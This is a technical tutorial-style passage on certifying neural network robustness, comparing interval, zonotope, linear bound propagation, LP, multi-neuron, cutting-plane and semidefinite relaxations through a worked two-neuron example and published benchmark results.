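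In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) built a zonotope verifier called DeepZ. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, with each input pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, they report 97% verification accuracy and an average running time of 133 seconds.

### The two lines around an unstable ReLU

A zonotope's strip must have parallel edges, but linear bound propagation gives each unstable neuron an upper and a lower line whose slopes can differ.

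The upper line follows from the shape of the ReLU. Its graph is convex, so a straight line between two points on it never passes below the graph between them. The line from (l, 0) to (u, u) has slope u/(u − l), which gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l) for every z in [l, u].

No other straight line does better at any point in the interval, because every valid upper line must be at or above both endpoints. (Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, print the denominator as u + l. This is a misprint: in the running example it would mean dividing by zero.)

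The lower line has the form αz. For positive z, the ReLU equals z, so αz stays at or below it only if α is at most 1. For negative z, the ReLU is 0, so αz stays at or below it only if α is at least 0. Therefore

ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any α in [0, 1].

The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −u l/(u − l). It depends on the interval's width and on how evenly the interval straddles zero. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with pre-activations in [−2, 18] to one with pre-activations in [−4, 4]. The first interval is more than twice as wide, but its largest gap is smaller (1.8 against 2) because a neuron that is on for nearly all of its range behaves almost like a stable one.

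Published methods differ in how they choose α:

- Fast-Lin, by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, uses α = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel.
- CROWN, by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, uses α = 1 if u is at least |l|, and α = 0 otherwise.
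- DeepPoly, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, also uses 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. It stores an interval for each neuron alongside the lines.

CROWN and DeepPoly consider only the two extreme slopes for the lower line because one of them always gives the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. This area consists of a triangle of size α l²/2 to the left of zero and a triangle of size (1 − α) u²/2 to the right. Their sum changes linearly with α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. If u is larger than |l|, α = 1 leaves less area, and if u is smaller, α = 0 does.

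### Substituting backwards to the input

The lines bound each neuron in terms of its own pre-activation, but the verifier needs a bound in terms of the network's input. It starts at the output and works backwards. Suppose it wants an upper bound on

q = c1 ReLU(z1) + … + cn ReLU(zn) + d.

If a coefficient c_i is positive, a larger ReLU output makes q larger, so the verifier replaces that ReLU with its upper line, and it uses the lower line if c_i is negative. It replaces a stable neuron's ReLU with z or 0. The bound on q is then linear in the pre-activations.

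Each pre-activation is an exact weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, so the verifier substitutes this sum and collects the terms. This gives a linear expression in the previous layer's ReLU outputs, the same form as the original q. The verifier repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. For a lower bound on q, it swaps the roles of the two lines.

Finally, the verifier evaluates the linear bound over the input box. If the bound is a · x + k and the box has centre x0 and radius r, its largest value is

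a · x0 + |a1| r1 + |a2| r2 + … + k,

and its smallest value has minus signs in front of the absolute values. This formula replaces an optimisation solver. It also adapts to other input regions. If the limit is on the Euclidean length ε of the whole change, for example, the sum of the |a_i| r_i terms becomes ε times the Euclidean length of a.

The lines depend on l and u, which the verifier has to find first. The first layer's pre-activations are linear in the input, so the box formula gives their exact bounds. With these, the verifier can draw the lines for the first layer and run a backward pass from each neuron in the second. It continues one layer at a time until it reaches the output.

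In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

With the same α for both neurons, the lower bound is

y ≥ αz1 + αz2 = 2αx1 ≥ −2α.

| Method | Enclosure of y on the full square |
|---|---|
| True range | [0, 2] |
| Intervals | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [0, 3] |
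| Linear bounds, α = 1/2 (Fast-Lin) | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [−2, 3] |

Fast-Lin matches the zonotope because its two lines are the edges of the zonotope's strip. Weng and colleagues note that Wong and Kolter had derived the same procedure for bounding the layers in a different way, from the dual of a linear program.

The smallest-area rule doesn't determine α in this example, because u = |l| and every α leaves the same area of 2 at each neuron. Yet the lower bound on y ranges from 0 to −2 depending on α. CROWN's rule uses α = 1 when u and |l| are equal, which gives the loosest bound here. Le and colleagues rank interval arithmetic as the loosest of the main methods, but it gives a tighter lower bound in this example than both Fast-Lin and CROWN. A verifier can also adjust α numerically to suit the property, which takes more computation.

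Both neurons are stable on the small box, so the substitution gives y = z1 + z2 = 2x1 with no approximation, and the enclosure is exactly [1, 2]. Linear bounds lose precision only at unstable neurons, while interval bounds can lose it at any layer that combines correlated values.

If a bound is too loose to prove the property, we can still use it to choose an input to test. The upper bound x1 + 2 is largest at x1 = 1, and the network outputs exactly 2 at every such input in the square. Any of these inputs is a counterexample to "y is at most 1.5", but they all satisfy "y is at most 2.5", so that property remains undecided. Li and colleagues find the input from the signs of the bound's coefficients, which takes almost no computation beyond the pass itself.

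### How the error grows with the region

A larger input region leaves more neurons unstable and moves the lines around them further apart. If the box in the example is centred at (0.75, 0) and both inputs vary by at most r, both neurons have l = 0.75 − 2r and u = 0.75 + 2r, so they stay on until r reaches 0.375.

| r | True maximum of y | Upper bound from lines | Upper bound from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
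| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.375 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.625 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.125 | 5.5 |

The interval bound is too high by 2r for every r. The linear bound is exact up to r = 0.375 and too high by r − 0.375 after that. An image classifier has thousands of neurons, which become unstable at different values of r, so its bounds usually get worse gradually.

### How the error grows with depth

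Depth loosens interval bounds even when every neuron is stable. The first layer of the example computes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. A second layer can undo this, because half the sum of z1 and z2 is x1, and half their difference is x2. Suppose each layer also adds biases large enough to keep every computed interval above zero, and the next layer subtracts them. Each pair of layers then returns its input unchanged, but interval arithmetic doubles the width. An input range of [−1, 1] becomes [−2, 2] after the first layer, and half the sum of two such intervals is still [−2, 2]. After ten pairs, the interval is 1,024 times too wide, while zonotopes and linear bounds remain exact.

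Linear bounds accumulate error when an earlier approximation makes a later neuron look unstable. We can add a neuron to the example that outputs t = ReLU(y − 2.5). Since y never exceeds 2 on the full square, the neuron is always off and t is always 0. Linear bounds with α = 0 place y in [0, 3], so the new pre-activation appears to lie in [−2.5, 0.5]. The verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable, and its upper line is y/6. Combined with y ≤ x1 + 2, this gives an upper bound of 0.5 on t. If the next layer multiplies t by 10, the error becomes 5.

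Errors compound across layers. For pre-activations in [−r, r], the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU is r/2, so doubling a neuron's calculated range doubles the error it passes on. Later layers start with wider ranges and add errors of their own.

Weng and colleagues measured the combined effect on digit classifiers. For each image, they searched by bisection for the largest change per pixel at which the bound on the margin was still positive. They recalculated all the neuron bounds at every trial size, because l and u change with the size of the box. They verified each margin against one randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives averages over 100 images for networks with 1,024 neurons per layer.

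| Layers | Proved with one Lipschitz factor per layer | Proved by Fast-Lin | Smallest change found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00263 | 0.03083 | 0.1291 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.02216 | 0.1484 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.00823 | 0.1303 |

The attack finds misclassified images at roughly the same distance in all three networks, but the radius that Fast-Lin can prove falls by almost three quarters from two layers to four. This suggests that the decline comes mostly from looser bounds rather than more fragile networks. The Lipschitz bound shrinks much faster, by a factor of more than 200.

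The last column gives only an upper limit on the true safe distance, since an attack can miss a closer counterexample. Gowal and colleagues show a digit for which a standard attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no error when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, although an exhaustive search found one.

On networks with only 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues could calculate the exact distance with Reluplex. Fast-Lin proved a radius of 0.0309 for two layers, where the exact distance was 0.0777, and 0.0229 for three layers, where it was 0.0682. These radii are between a third and two fifths of the exact distances, and Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

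CROWN's more flexible lower lines recover some of the loss. On the four-layer digit network, Zhang and colleagues raised the average proved radius by 21%, from 0.00823 to 0.00997. On a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, they raised it by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. These gains are useful but small compared with the gap between the proved radii and the distances at which attacks succeed.

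### What one pass costs

We can compare running times on a network with L layers of n neurons and about n inputs. Multiplying by the weights takes most of the time, so we can count multiplications.

Interval arithmetic multiplies one vector by W and another by |W| in each layer. Each product takes n² multiplications, so the whole network takes about 2Ln², roughly as many as running the network on two inputs.

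A zonotope has a coefficient for every noise term. It starts with n terms, one per input, and each layer can add up to n more. At layer i, each neuron's form therefore has up to i × n coefficients, and passing them through the weights takes up to i × n³ multiplications. The total over L layers is about L²n³/2. If few neurons are unstable, the verifier adds few terms and needs far fewer multiplications.

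Linear bound propagation starts a backward pass from every neuron. For the n neurons of layer i, the verifier multiplies an n × n table of coefficients by the weights of each earlier layer, which takes (i − 1) × n³ multiplications. Summing over L layers gives about L²n³/2 multiplications for the upper bounds and the same number for the lower bounds. Zhang and colleagues also give a growth rate proportional to L²n³ for CROWN.

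| Method | Approximate multiplications | Effect of doubling the width | Effect of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2Ln² | 4 times the work | 2 times |
| Zonotopes | up to L²n³/2 | 8 times | 4 times |
| Linear bounds | L²n³ | 8 times | 4 times |

Most of the computation in linear bound propagation goes into bounding the hidden neurons. Once their bounds are known, a single backward pass for one margin takes only about Ln² multiplications. A verifier can therefore get the hidden bounds from interval arithmetic and use lines only for the final margin. The total computation then stays close to that of interval arithmetic, but the lines are looser because l and u are further apart.

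*Clip-and-Verify* reports that, for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recalculating all the linear bounds after a change to the input region can take 10 seconds. Evaluating the old linear expressions over the new box instead takes 0.3 seconds. This shortcut is sound if the new box lies inside the old one, because lines that are valid over the larger region are also valid over the smaller one. However, they are looser than freshly calculated lines would be.

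Running times were already short in 2018. Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image on the two-layer digit network in the table and 2.25 seconds on the four-layer one. CROWN took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin in direct comparisons and handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The work is almost entirely matrix products, which suit graphics processors. The presentation *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* identifies backward substitution as the step that takes the most computation and describes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster, except on some networks trained to resist attacks.

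### Why this scales better than listing the pieces

With k unstable neurons, an exact method may have to check 2^k activation patterns. Linear bound propagation bounds each unstable neuron with two lines that hold whether the neuron is on or off, so it uses 2k lines. For 100 unstable neurons, that is 200 lines, compared with up to about 10^30 activation patterns.

The final step likewise covers all the inputs at once. A linear function over a box reaches its maximum and minimum at corners, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corners, so the verifier can bound the function over infinitely many inputs with one short sum. For a network with the ACAS Xu shape, which has at most about 2 × 10^38 pieces, computing all the upper bounds takes fewer than 2 million multiplications, and computing the lower bounds takes the same number.

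The verifier is then no longer guaranteed to reach an answer. The property "y is at most 2.5" is true on the whole square, but intervals give an upper bound of 4 and the other methods give 3, so all of them return "unknown". On the small box, the upper bounds are 2.5 for intervals and 2 for the others, so every method proves the property.

No polynomial-time method can remove this weakness completely unless P = NP. Weng and colleagues prove this for the case where the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. Under that limit, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a proved radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one on every network, where n is the number of neurons.

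## What do tighter relaxations gain, and what do they cost?

The example network's true maximum on the full square is 2, but linear bound propagation gives an upper bound of 3, so it cannot prove that "y is at most 2.5". A verifier can use more computation to narrow this relaxation gap without listing the pieces. It can compute tighter bounds from its existing constraints, by solving an optimisation problem or tuning the lines, or it can add new constraints that link several neurons. In the example, only new constraints bring the upper bound below 3.

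### The triangle relaxation as a linear program

Let a stand for the output of a ReLU with pre-activation z. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, three linear constraints enclose the graph:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The constraints form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between its input bounds l and u. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower edges, which bound propagation replaces with a single line αz. The network's other layers are already linear, so finding the largest or smallest output under these constraints is a linear program (LP).

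*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) sets up this LP to minimise the robustness margin over each rival label.

In the example, the LP maximises y = a1 + a2. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives z1 = z2 = 1, and at z = 1 the upper line allows a = 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. Setting a1 = a2 = 1.5 satisfies every constraint and gives y = 3. The backward substitution already showed that these constraints imply y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so the LP's maximum is exactly 3. No convex relaxation that ties each ReLU only to its own pre-activation can give a bound below 3, because its set for each ReLU must contain the triangle and therefore allows the same point.

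The LP does improve the lower bound, from the −2 given by CROWN's choice of slopes to the exact minimum of 0, because it keeps the constraints a1 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ 0.

The tighter relaxation requires solving a large optimisation problem for each margin, with a variable for every neuron. Wong and Kolter considered standard solvers impractical for this. *Clip-and-Verify* gives more recent timings for a related task, tightening hidden neurons' bounds with extra linear constraints. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even when stopped after ten iterations, while *Clip-and-Verify*'s routine took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor and reached comparable accuracy.

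### A bound from the dual problem

Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using LP duality. If we multiply each constraint by a non-negative weight and add the results, we get another valid inequality. Any weights that leave the output on one side and a number on the other therefore give a valid bound, and the best weights give the LP's exact answer. In the example, a weight of 1 on each of

a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1, a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 and x1 ≤ 1

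gives y ≤ 3. Backward substitution is a quick way to find such weights.

The free slope α is one of these weights. Weighting a ≥ z by α and a ≥ 0 by 1 − α gives a ≥ αz, the lower line from the previous section. Wong and Kolter prove that the dual problem can be written as a backward pass through the network, with one free α between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. Every choice of these α values gives a valid bound, so they set α = u/(u − l) for every unstable neuron and compute a bound in a single pass.

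This bound is looser than the LP's, but it is fast enough to use during training, and a loose relaxation can be enough for a network whose weights were trained to suit it. Wong and Kolter trained a digit classifier to improve its provable bound, and its test error is provably less than 5.8% when every pixel can change by up to 0.1.

### Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searches for good slopes instead of fixing them. Its method, now known as α-CROWN, starts with each slope α between 0 and 1 and computes the output bound with a backward pass. It then uses automatic differentiation, as in network training, to calculate how the bound changes with each α, and moves every α a small step in the direction that tightens the bound. If an α leaves the range, the method moves it back to the nearest end. Every intermediate bound is valid, so the verifier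 can stop at any time.

In the example, the lower bound on y is the minimum of α1 z1 + α2 z2 over the square, which is

−|α1 + α2| − |α1 − α2|.

At CROWN's slopes, α1 = α2 = 1, the lower bound is −2. A gradient step of size 0.5 lowers both slopes to 0.5 and raises the bound to −1. A second step lowers both slopes to 0 and raises the bound to 0, the exact minimum. The upper bound stays at 3 because its calculation uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope.

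If α-CROWN and the LP use the same l and u for every hidden neuron, the best slopes give the same bound as the LP, since the slopes are the LP's dual variables. Xu and colleagues credit this equivalence to Salman and colleagues. But α-CROWN can also tune the slopes in the passes that calculate l and u, and then it can give a tighter bound than an LP with fixed hidden bounds.

We can see this by adding a neuron to the example that outputs ReLU(−y). Since y is never negative, this neuron always outputs 0. CROWN's bounds place y in [−2, 3], and therefore the new neuron's pre-activation, −y, in [−3, 2]. The triangle's upper line is then 0.4(−y + 3), and an LP built on these bounds gives a maximum output of 1.2, at y = 0. If α-CROWN tunes the slopes in the pass that bounds this neuron, they fall to 0, the upper bound on −y becomes 0, and the neuron is stable with an output of 0. An LP could match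 this, but the verifier would have to solve two more LPs for every hidden neuron.

Xu and colleagues built a verifier on α-CROWN that, on a single graphics processor, ran about 30 times faster than a basic verifier that solved linear programs. Both split hard problems into cases, but the α-CROWN verifier also processed many cases in parallel, so the speedup doesn't measure the bounding step alone.

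The algorithm leaves the programmer several choices that affect the bounds. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a C++ implementation, and compares it with auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind the two highest-placed verifiers in the last two competitions. Luna gives a neuron a separate slope for each backward pass that goes through it, and tunes the lower and upper output bounds separately. Each tuning step optimizes only the output bound and can loosen a hidden neuron's bounds, so Luna keeps the tightest hidden bounds found so far.

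Luna and auto_LiRPA each ran 20 tuning steps on 11 sets of competition problems. On an ordinary processor, Luna's average output interval was narrower than auto_LiRPA's on five sets, the same on four and very slightly wider on two. On the ACAS Xu networks, Luna's average width was 867 and its average time 1.4 seconds, compared with 883 and 6.2 seconds for auto_LiRPA. On a set of larger image classifiers, Luna finished 170 of 200 problems within five minutes and auto_LiRPA finished 100. With a graphics processor, both finished all 200, Luna in an average of 13 seconds and auto_LiRPA in 25. The graphics processor didn't help on small networks, and Luna's average time on ACAS Xu rose to 3.9 seconds. LeCates and Wu count a run as finished even if its verdict is "unknown", so these figures don't measure how many properties the narrower intervals prove.

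According to *Clip-and-Verify*, verifiers that split the problem into cases compute the bounds on hidden neurons once, before splitting, and then tune only the final bound, because hidden neurons far outnumber outputs.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

The LP's false maximum has both neurons at z = 1 and a = 1.5. For each neuron, this point lies on the triangle's upper edge and is a weighted average of (2, 2) and (−2, 0), with weights 3/4 and 1/4. If z1 and z2 each equal 2 with weight 3/4, at least half of the weight must fall on inputs where both equal 2, but the square contains no such inputs. The triangle relaxation still allows this point because it treats the two ReLUs separately.

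A joint constraint can:

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ x1 + 1.

To prove it, move x1 to the left. ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 is a convex function of the inputs, because a ReLU of a linear function is convex and adding convex and linear functions preserves convexity. A convex function on a square reaches its maximum at a corner, so four checks are enough:

| Corner (x1, x2) | ReLU(z1) | ReLU(z2) | Sum minus x1 |
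|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The left side is therefore at most 1 everywhere, which gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, the exact maximum.

To find such a constraint, a verifier needs more than the separate ranges of z1 and z2. Since x1 = (z1 + z2)/2, the constraint is equivalent to ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − (z1 + z2)/2 ≤ 1. If the verifier knows only that z1 and z2 each lie in [−2, 2], it has to allow z1 = z2 = 2, where the left side is 4 − 2 = 2. Adding the two upper lines gives the same limit of 2. The limit of 1 holds because (z1, z2) lies in a diamond, so the verifier also has to bound combinations such as z1 + z2 and z1 − z2.

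A constraint can also link a single ReLU to several pre-activations. On the square, ReLU(z1) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(z2) ≤ 1 − x2, where x2 = (z1 − z2)/2. Adding these inequalities gives y ≤ 2 again. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, count any relaxation that constrains the inputs and outputs of a group of neurons as multi-neuron.

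Mao and colleagues describe k-ReLU, from 2019, as the first multi-neuron relaxation. It takes up to k unstable neurons in one layer and computes linear constraints on their joint inputs and outputs. The computation grows quickly with k because a group of k neurons has up to 2^k on/off patterns and there are more possible groups. For example, 100 unstable neurons form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. PRIMA, from 2022, approximates the convex set around each group, so a verifier can handle more and larger groups. Mao and colleagues note that multi-neuron relaxations still take much more computation to solve than single-neuron ones, and that in some cases k-ReLU is no tighter than the triangle relaxation.

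Shmuel and Katz add joint constraints for only a few neurons. Their method runs DeepPoly, scores the unstable neurons by how much they seem to loosen the output bound, and picks two or three from one layer. Two neurons give four possible constraints, one for each pair of signs, and three neurons give 20. To find the constant in each constraint, the method splits the chosen neurons into their on/off cases, bounds each case and keeps the weakest bound. In the example, ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − x1 equals x1, x2, −x2 or −x1 in the four cases. None exceeds 1, so the constant is 1. An LP solver then uses the new constraints to tighten the other neurons' bounds.

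With a limit of almost four hours per problem, the Marabou verifier solved 301 of 344 robustness problems when it ran the new step once at the start and plain DeepPoly afterwards. It solved 202 with DeepPoly alone. A version with joint constraints on nearly all neurons solved just 94, because it spent so long building constraints. On 100 problems for a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, Marabou solved 98 with the new step, 33 with DeepPoly alone, and none with joint constraints on nearly all neurons.

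The full version did best on one network, where it solved all 36 problems, compared with 29 for the partial version. Most of the networks used LeakyReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to 0, and none used only ReLUs, so the size of the gain may differ on ordinary ReLU networks.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear constraint that holds for the real network but excludes the current optimum of the relaxation. The joint constraint above is a cut, since the LP's optimum has a1 + a2 = 3 while x1 + 1 is only 2. An LP solver can simply add it to its list. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, brings cuts into bound propagation, which has no such list, by giving each cut a multiplier m of at least 0. In the example this gives

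y ≤ a1 + a2 + m(x1 + 1 − a1 − a2).

The bracket is never negative, so the inequality is valid for every such m. For m between 0 and 1, replacing a1 and a2 with their upper lines gives y ≤ x1 + 2 − m, which is at most 3 − m. As gradient steps raise m from 0 to 1, the bound falls from 3 to 2. GCP-CROWN tunes the multipliers this way, together with the slopes.

Finding useful cuts is harder. GCP-CROWN gets them from a mixed-integer solver, which handles problems where some variables must be whole numbers and routinely generates cuts. The exact problem is of this kind because it has a variable for each unstable neuron that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it's off. A cut may involve neurons from different layers. But *Clip-and-Verify* points out that cuts which refine the final bound don't directly tighten the hidden neurons' bounds, so the triangles stay as wide as before.

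In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only small gains from cuts, though their test conditions don't suit cuts. They limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image rather than the change in each pixel. They left out GCP-CROWN because its solver can't generate proper cuts for such regions. Instead, they compared BICCOS, a later cutting-plane verifier, with β-CROWN, which splits neurons into cases but adds no cuts. On 14 networks, with 150 seconds per image, cuts raised the share of images proved robust by 0 to 1.5 percentage points.

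### Semidefinite relaxations

We can describe a ReLU exactly with two inequalities and a product:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a(a − z) = 0.

The product forces a to be either 0 or z. Products make the problem non-convex, so a semidefinite program (SDP) replaces each one with a new variable and arranges these variables in a table with a row and a column for every neuron and input. The square of any weighted sum of real neuron values is at least 0. The SDP requires the table to satisfy this condition for every choice of weights, but it doesn't require the entries to be products of actual numbers.

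The table links all the neurons, so an SDP can get below 3 in the example. The product equations are a1² = a1(x1 + x2) and a2² = a2(x1 − x2). Write s = a1 + a2 and d = a1 − a2. Adding the equations gives

(s² + d²)/2 = x1 s + x2 d ≤ |s| + |d|,

because x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. This rearranges to (|s| − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² ≤ 2, so s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The same argument works for every table the SDP allows, and one of those tables reaches this value. The SDP's bound on y is therefore about 2.41, which is not exact but is enough to prove "y is at most 2.5".

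An SDP needs much more computation as the network grows because its table has an entry for every pair of neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the table has 100 million entries, and Chiu and colleagues describe SDPs as computationally prohibitive beyond that size.

The doubly non-negative relaxation is a stricter version of the ordinary SDP. For each neuron, let b = a − z, the amount by which z falls below zero, or 0 if the neuron is on. All the a's and b's are non-negative, so their products must be too. The ordinary SDP doesn't enforce this, and its optimum in the example gives b1 × b2 the impossible value −0.21. Requiring non-negative entries excludes that table and brings the bound below 2.41. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) plots both relaxations for this pair of ReLUs and shows that the stricter one allows a smaller set.

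Their experiments used very small random networks. On 100 networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, their method matched the exact answer 95% of the time, while the ordinary SDP left significant gaps. A standard solver for the full relaxation ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 layers of 11 neurons. To save memory, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues write the table as the product of a matrix with two columns and its transpose. This makes the problem non-convex again, so the solver may stop at a local optimum, which isn't a valid bound. They then search for a certificate that the optimum is global. In their experiments the search never certified a wrong answer, but it required solving another SDP of the original size. The method can't provide proofs for large networks until someone finds a way to do that step with less computation.

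*SDP-CROWN* takes a different route to larger networks: it uses semidefinite theory to derive better lines for bound propagation. It targets limits on Euclidean length. Suppose the inputs of the example lie in the disc of radius 1 instead of the square. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the output is

y = x1 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

Interval bounds allow both |z1| and |z2| to reach √2, which gives y ≤ x1 + 1.41. But on the disc, z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 2, so |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 and y ≤ x1 + 1. The added constant is smaller by a factor of √2, and the new upper bound of 2 is exact. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) proves that, for a one-neuron network and a region centred at zero, the improvement can reach a factor of √n in n dimensions. It also reports results on networks with up to 65,000 neurons.

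This works well only if the set stays close to round. A layer's weights can squash a ball into a long, tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN then encloses it in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which can be far too wide if the true set is thin. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape, replace the semidefinite condition with one that implies it and takes less computation, and tune the slopes for the smaller set. On one classifier of small colour photographs, trained to resist attacks, this raised the share of images proved robust from 9% to 39.5% and the average time from 8 to 25 seconds.

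### The methods side by side

Figures in the table are comparable only if they have the same letter, because different letters mean different networks, hardware or measures. Test C uses the colour-photograph classifier just described, with changes of Euclidean length up to 32/255. Times are averages, and those for test D include only solved problems.

| Method | What it constrains | Main cost | Measured result | Test |
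|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle LP | Each ReLU and its own pre-activation | An LP solver for each margin | About 30 times slower than α-CROWN when both split into cases (Xu and colleagues) | A |
| Dual with fixed slopes | As above, without finding the LP's optimum | One backward pass per margin | Test error provably below 5.8% after special training (Wong and Kolter) | B |
| α-CROWN | As above, with tuned slopes and hidden bounds | Many repeated passes | 0.5% of images proved, 2.5 s (Chiu and colleagues) | C |
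| β-CROWN | As above, with neurons split into cases | Bounds for every case | 12.5%, 122 s (Chiu and colleagues) | C |
| Cutting planes (BICCOS) | Several neurons, plus splitting | Finding cuts, and bounds for every case | 13.5%, 123 s (Chiu and colleagues) | C |
| SDP-CROWN | A whole layer, by an axis-aligned ellipsoid | Repeated passes with an extra parameter | 9%, 8 s (Chiu and colleagues) | C |
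| SDP-CROWN with tilted sets | A whole layer, by the image of an ellipsoid | Products between pairs of the layer's inputs | 39.5%, 25 s (Chiu and colleagues) | C |
| DeepPoly in Marabou | Each ReLU and its own pre-activation | Backward passes | 202 of 344 problems, 751 s (Shmuel and Katz) | D |
| Partial multi-neuron | Two or three chosen neurons | Extra LPs at the start | 301 of 344, 619 s (Shmuel and Katz) | D |
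| Multi-neuron on nearly all neurons | Small groups in every layer | Constraints for every group | 94 of 344, 4,622 s (Shmuel and Katz) | D |
| Doubly non-negative | All pairs of neurons | A table with an entry for every pair | Exact on 95% of tiny random networks (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues) | E |

### When extra tightness changes a verdict

A tighter bound changes the verdict only if the property's limit lies between the old bound and the new one. For "y is at most c" on the full square, the cheapest method that succeeds depends on c:

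| Limit c | Cheapest method above that proves the property |
|---|---|
| 4 or more | Intervals |
| 3 to 4 | Linear bounds |
| 2.42 to 3 | A joint constraint or an SDP |
| 2 to 2.41 | A joint constraint |
| Below 2 | None, because the property is false |

At c = 3.5, every step beyond linear bounds is wasted.

A tighter relaxation can also help inside the network by making a neuron stable. The previous section added the neuron ReLU(y − 2.5), whose pre-activation bounds were [−2.5, 0.5]. With the joint constraint, y is at most 2 and the pre-activation is at most −0.5, so the neuron is always off and passes on no error. Lowering the bound on y from 3 to only 2.6 would have reduced the error but left the neuron unstable.

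Experiments show the same dependence on the size of the region. Chiu and colleagues found that the bounds from α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and their own method were fairly close for small changes to an image but differed more as the changes grew. Shmuel and Katz found that several dozen easy problems on every network but one took longer with the joint constraints than without them, since DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough.

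Training can also make a fast method competitive. Chiu and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to keep its Lipschitz bound small. Multiplying one Lipschitz factor per layer proved 77% of the images robust in one second each, and the tilted-set method proved 82.5% in five seconds each. β-CROWN proved none of them within 150 seconds. On the five networks without this training, the Lipschitz product proved no images robust, while the tilted-set method proved between 37.5% and 90.5%. Splitting neurons into cases raised this to between 42% and 96.5%.

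## Can any convex relaxation be exact?

In the running example, one joint constraint lowered the upper bound to the true maximum. In principle, every network has a convex relaxation that gives exact bounds. It is the convex hull of all pairs (x, f(x)) with x in the input region, which is the smallest convex set containing them. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of real pairs, so its output can't lie above the true maximum or below the true minimum. But according to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem. Practical verifiers therefore relax the network in parts, such as single neurons or layers, and each of these approaches gives inexact bounds on some networks.

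### The single-neuron barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes in one framework most of the fast bounding methods of the time, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's dual method. These methods all constrain a ReLU's output only through its own pre-activation, so none of them can give tighter bounds than the triangle LP when the LP's hidden bounds l and u are also the tightest that triangle LPs can give.

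Salman and colleagues prove that one kind of dual method, which attaches multipliers to the exact ReLU equations, has the same best bound as relaxing those equations first. They call this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the running example, the barrier is 3 and the true maximum is 2.

They then calculated the barrier for trained classifiers. For each image, they solved two LPs per hidden neuron, layer by layer, to get the tightest bounds l and u, and then one LP per rival label. The experiments ran on 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years.

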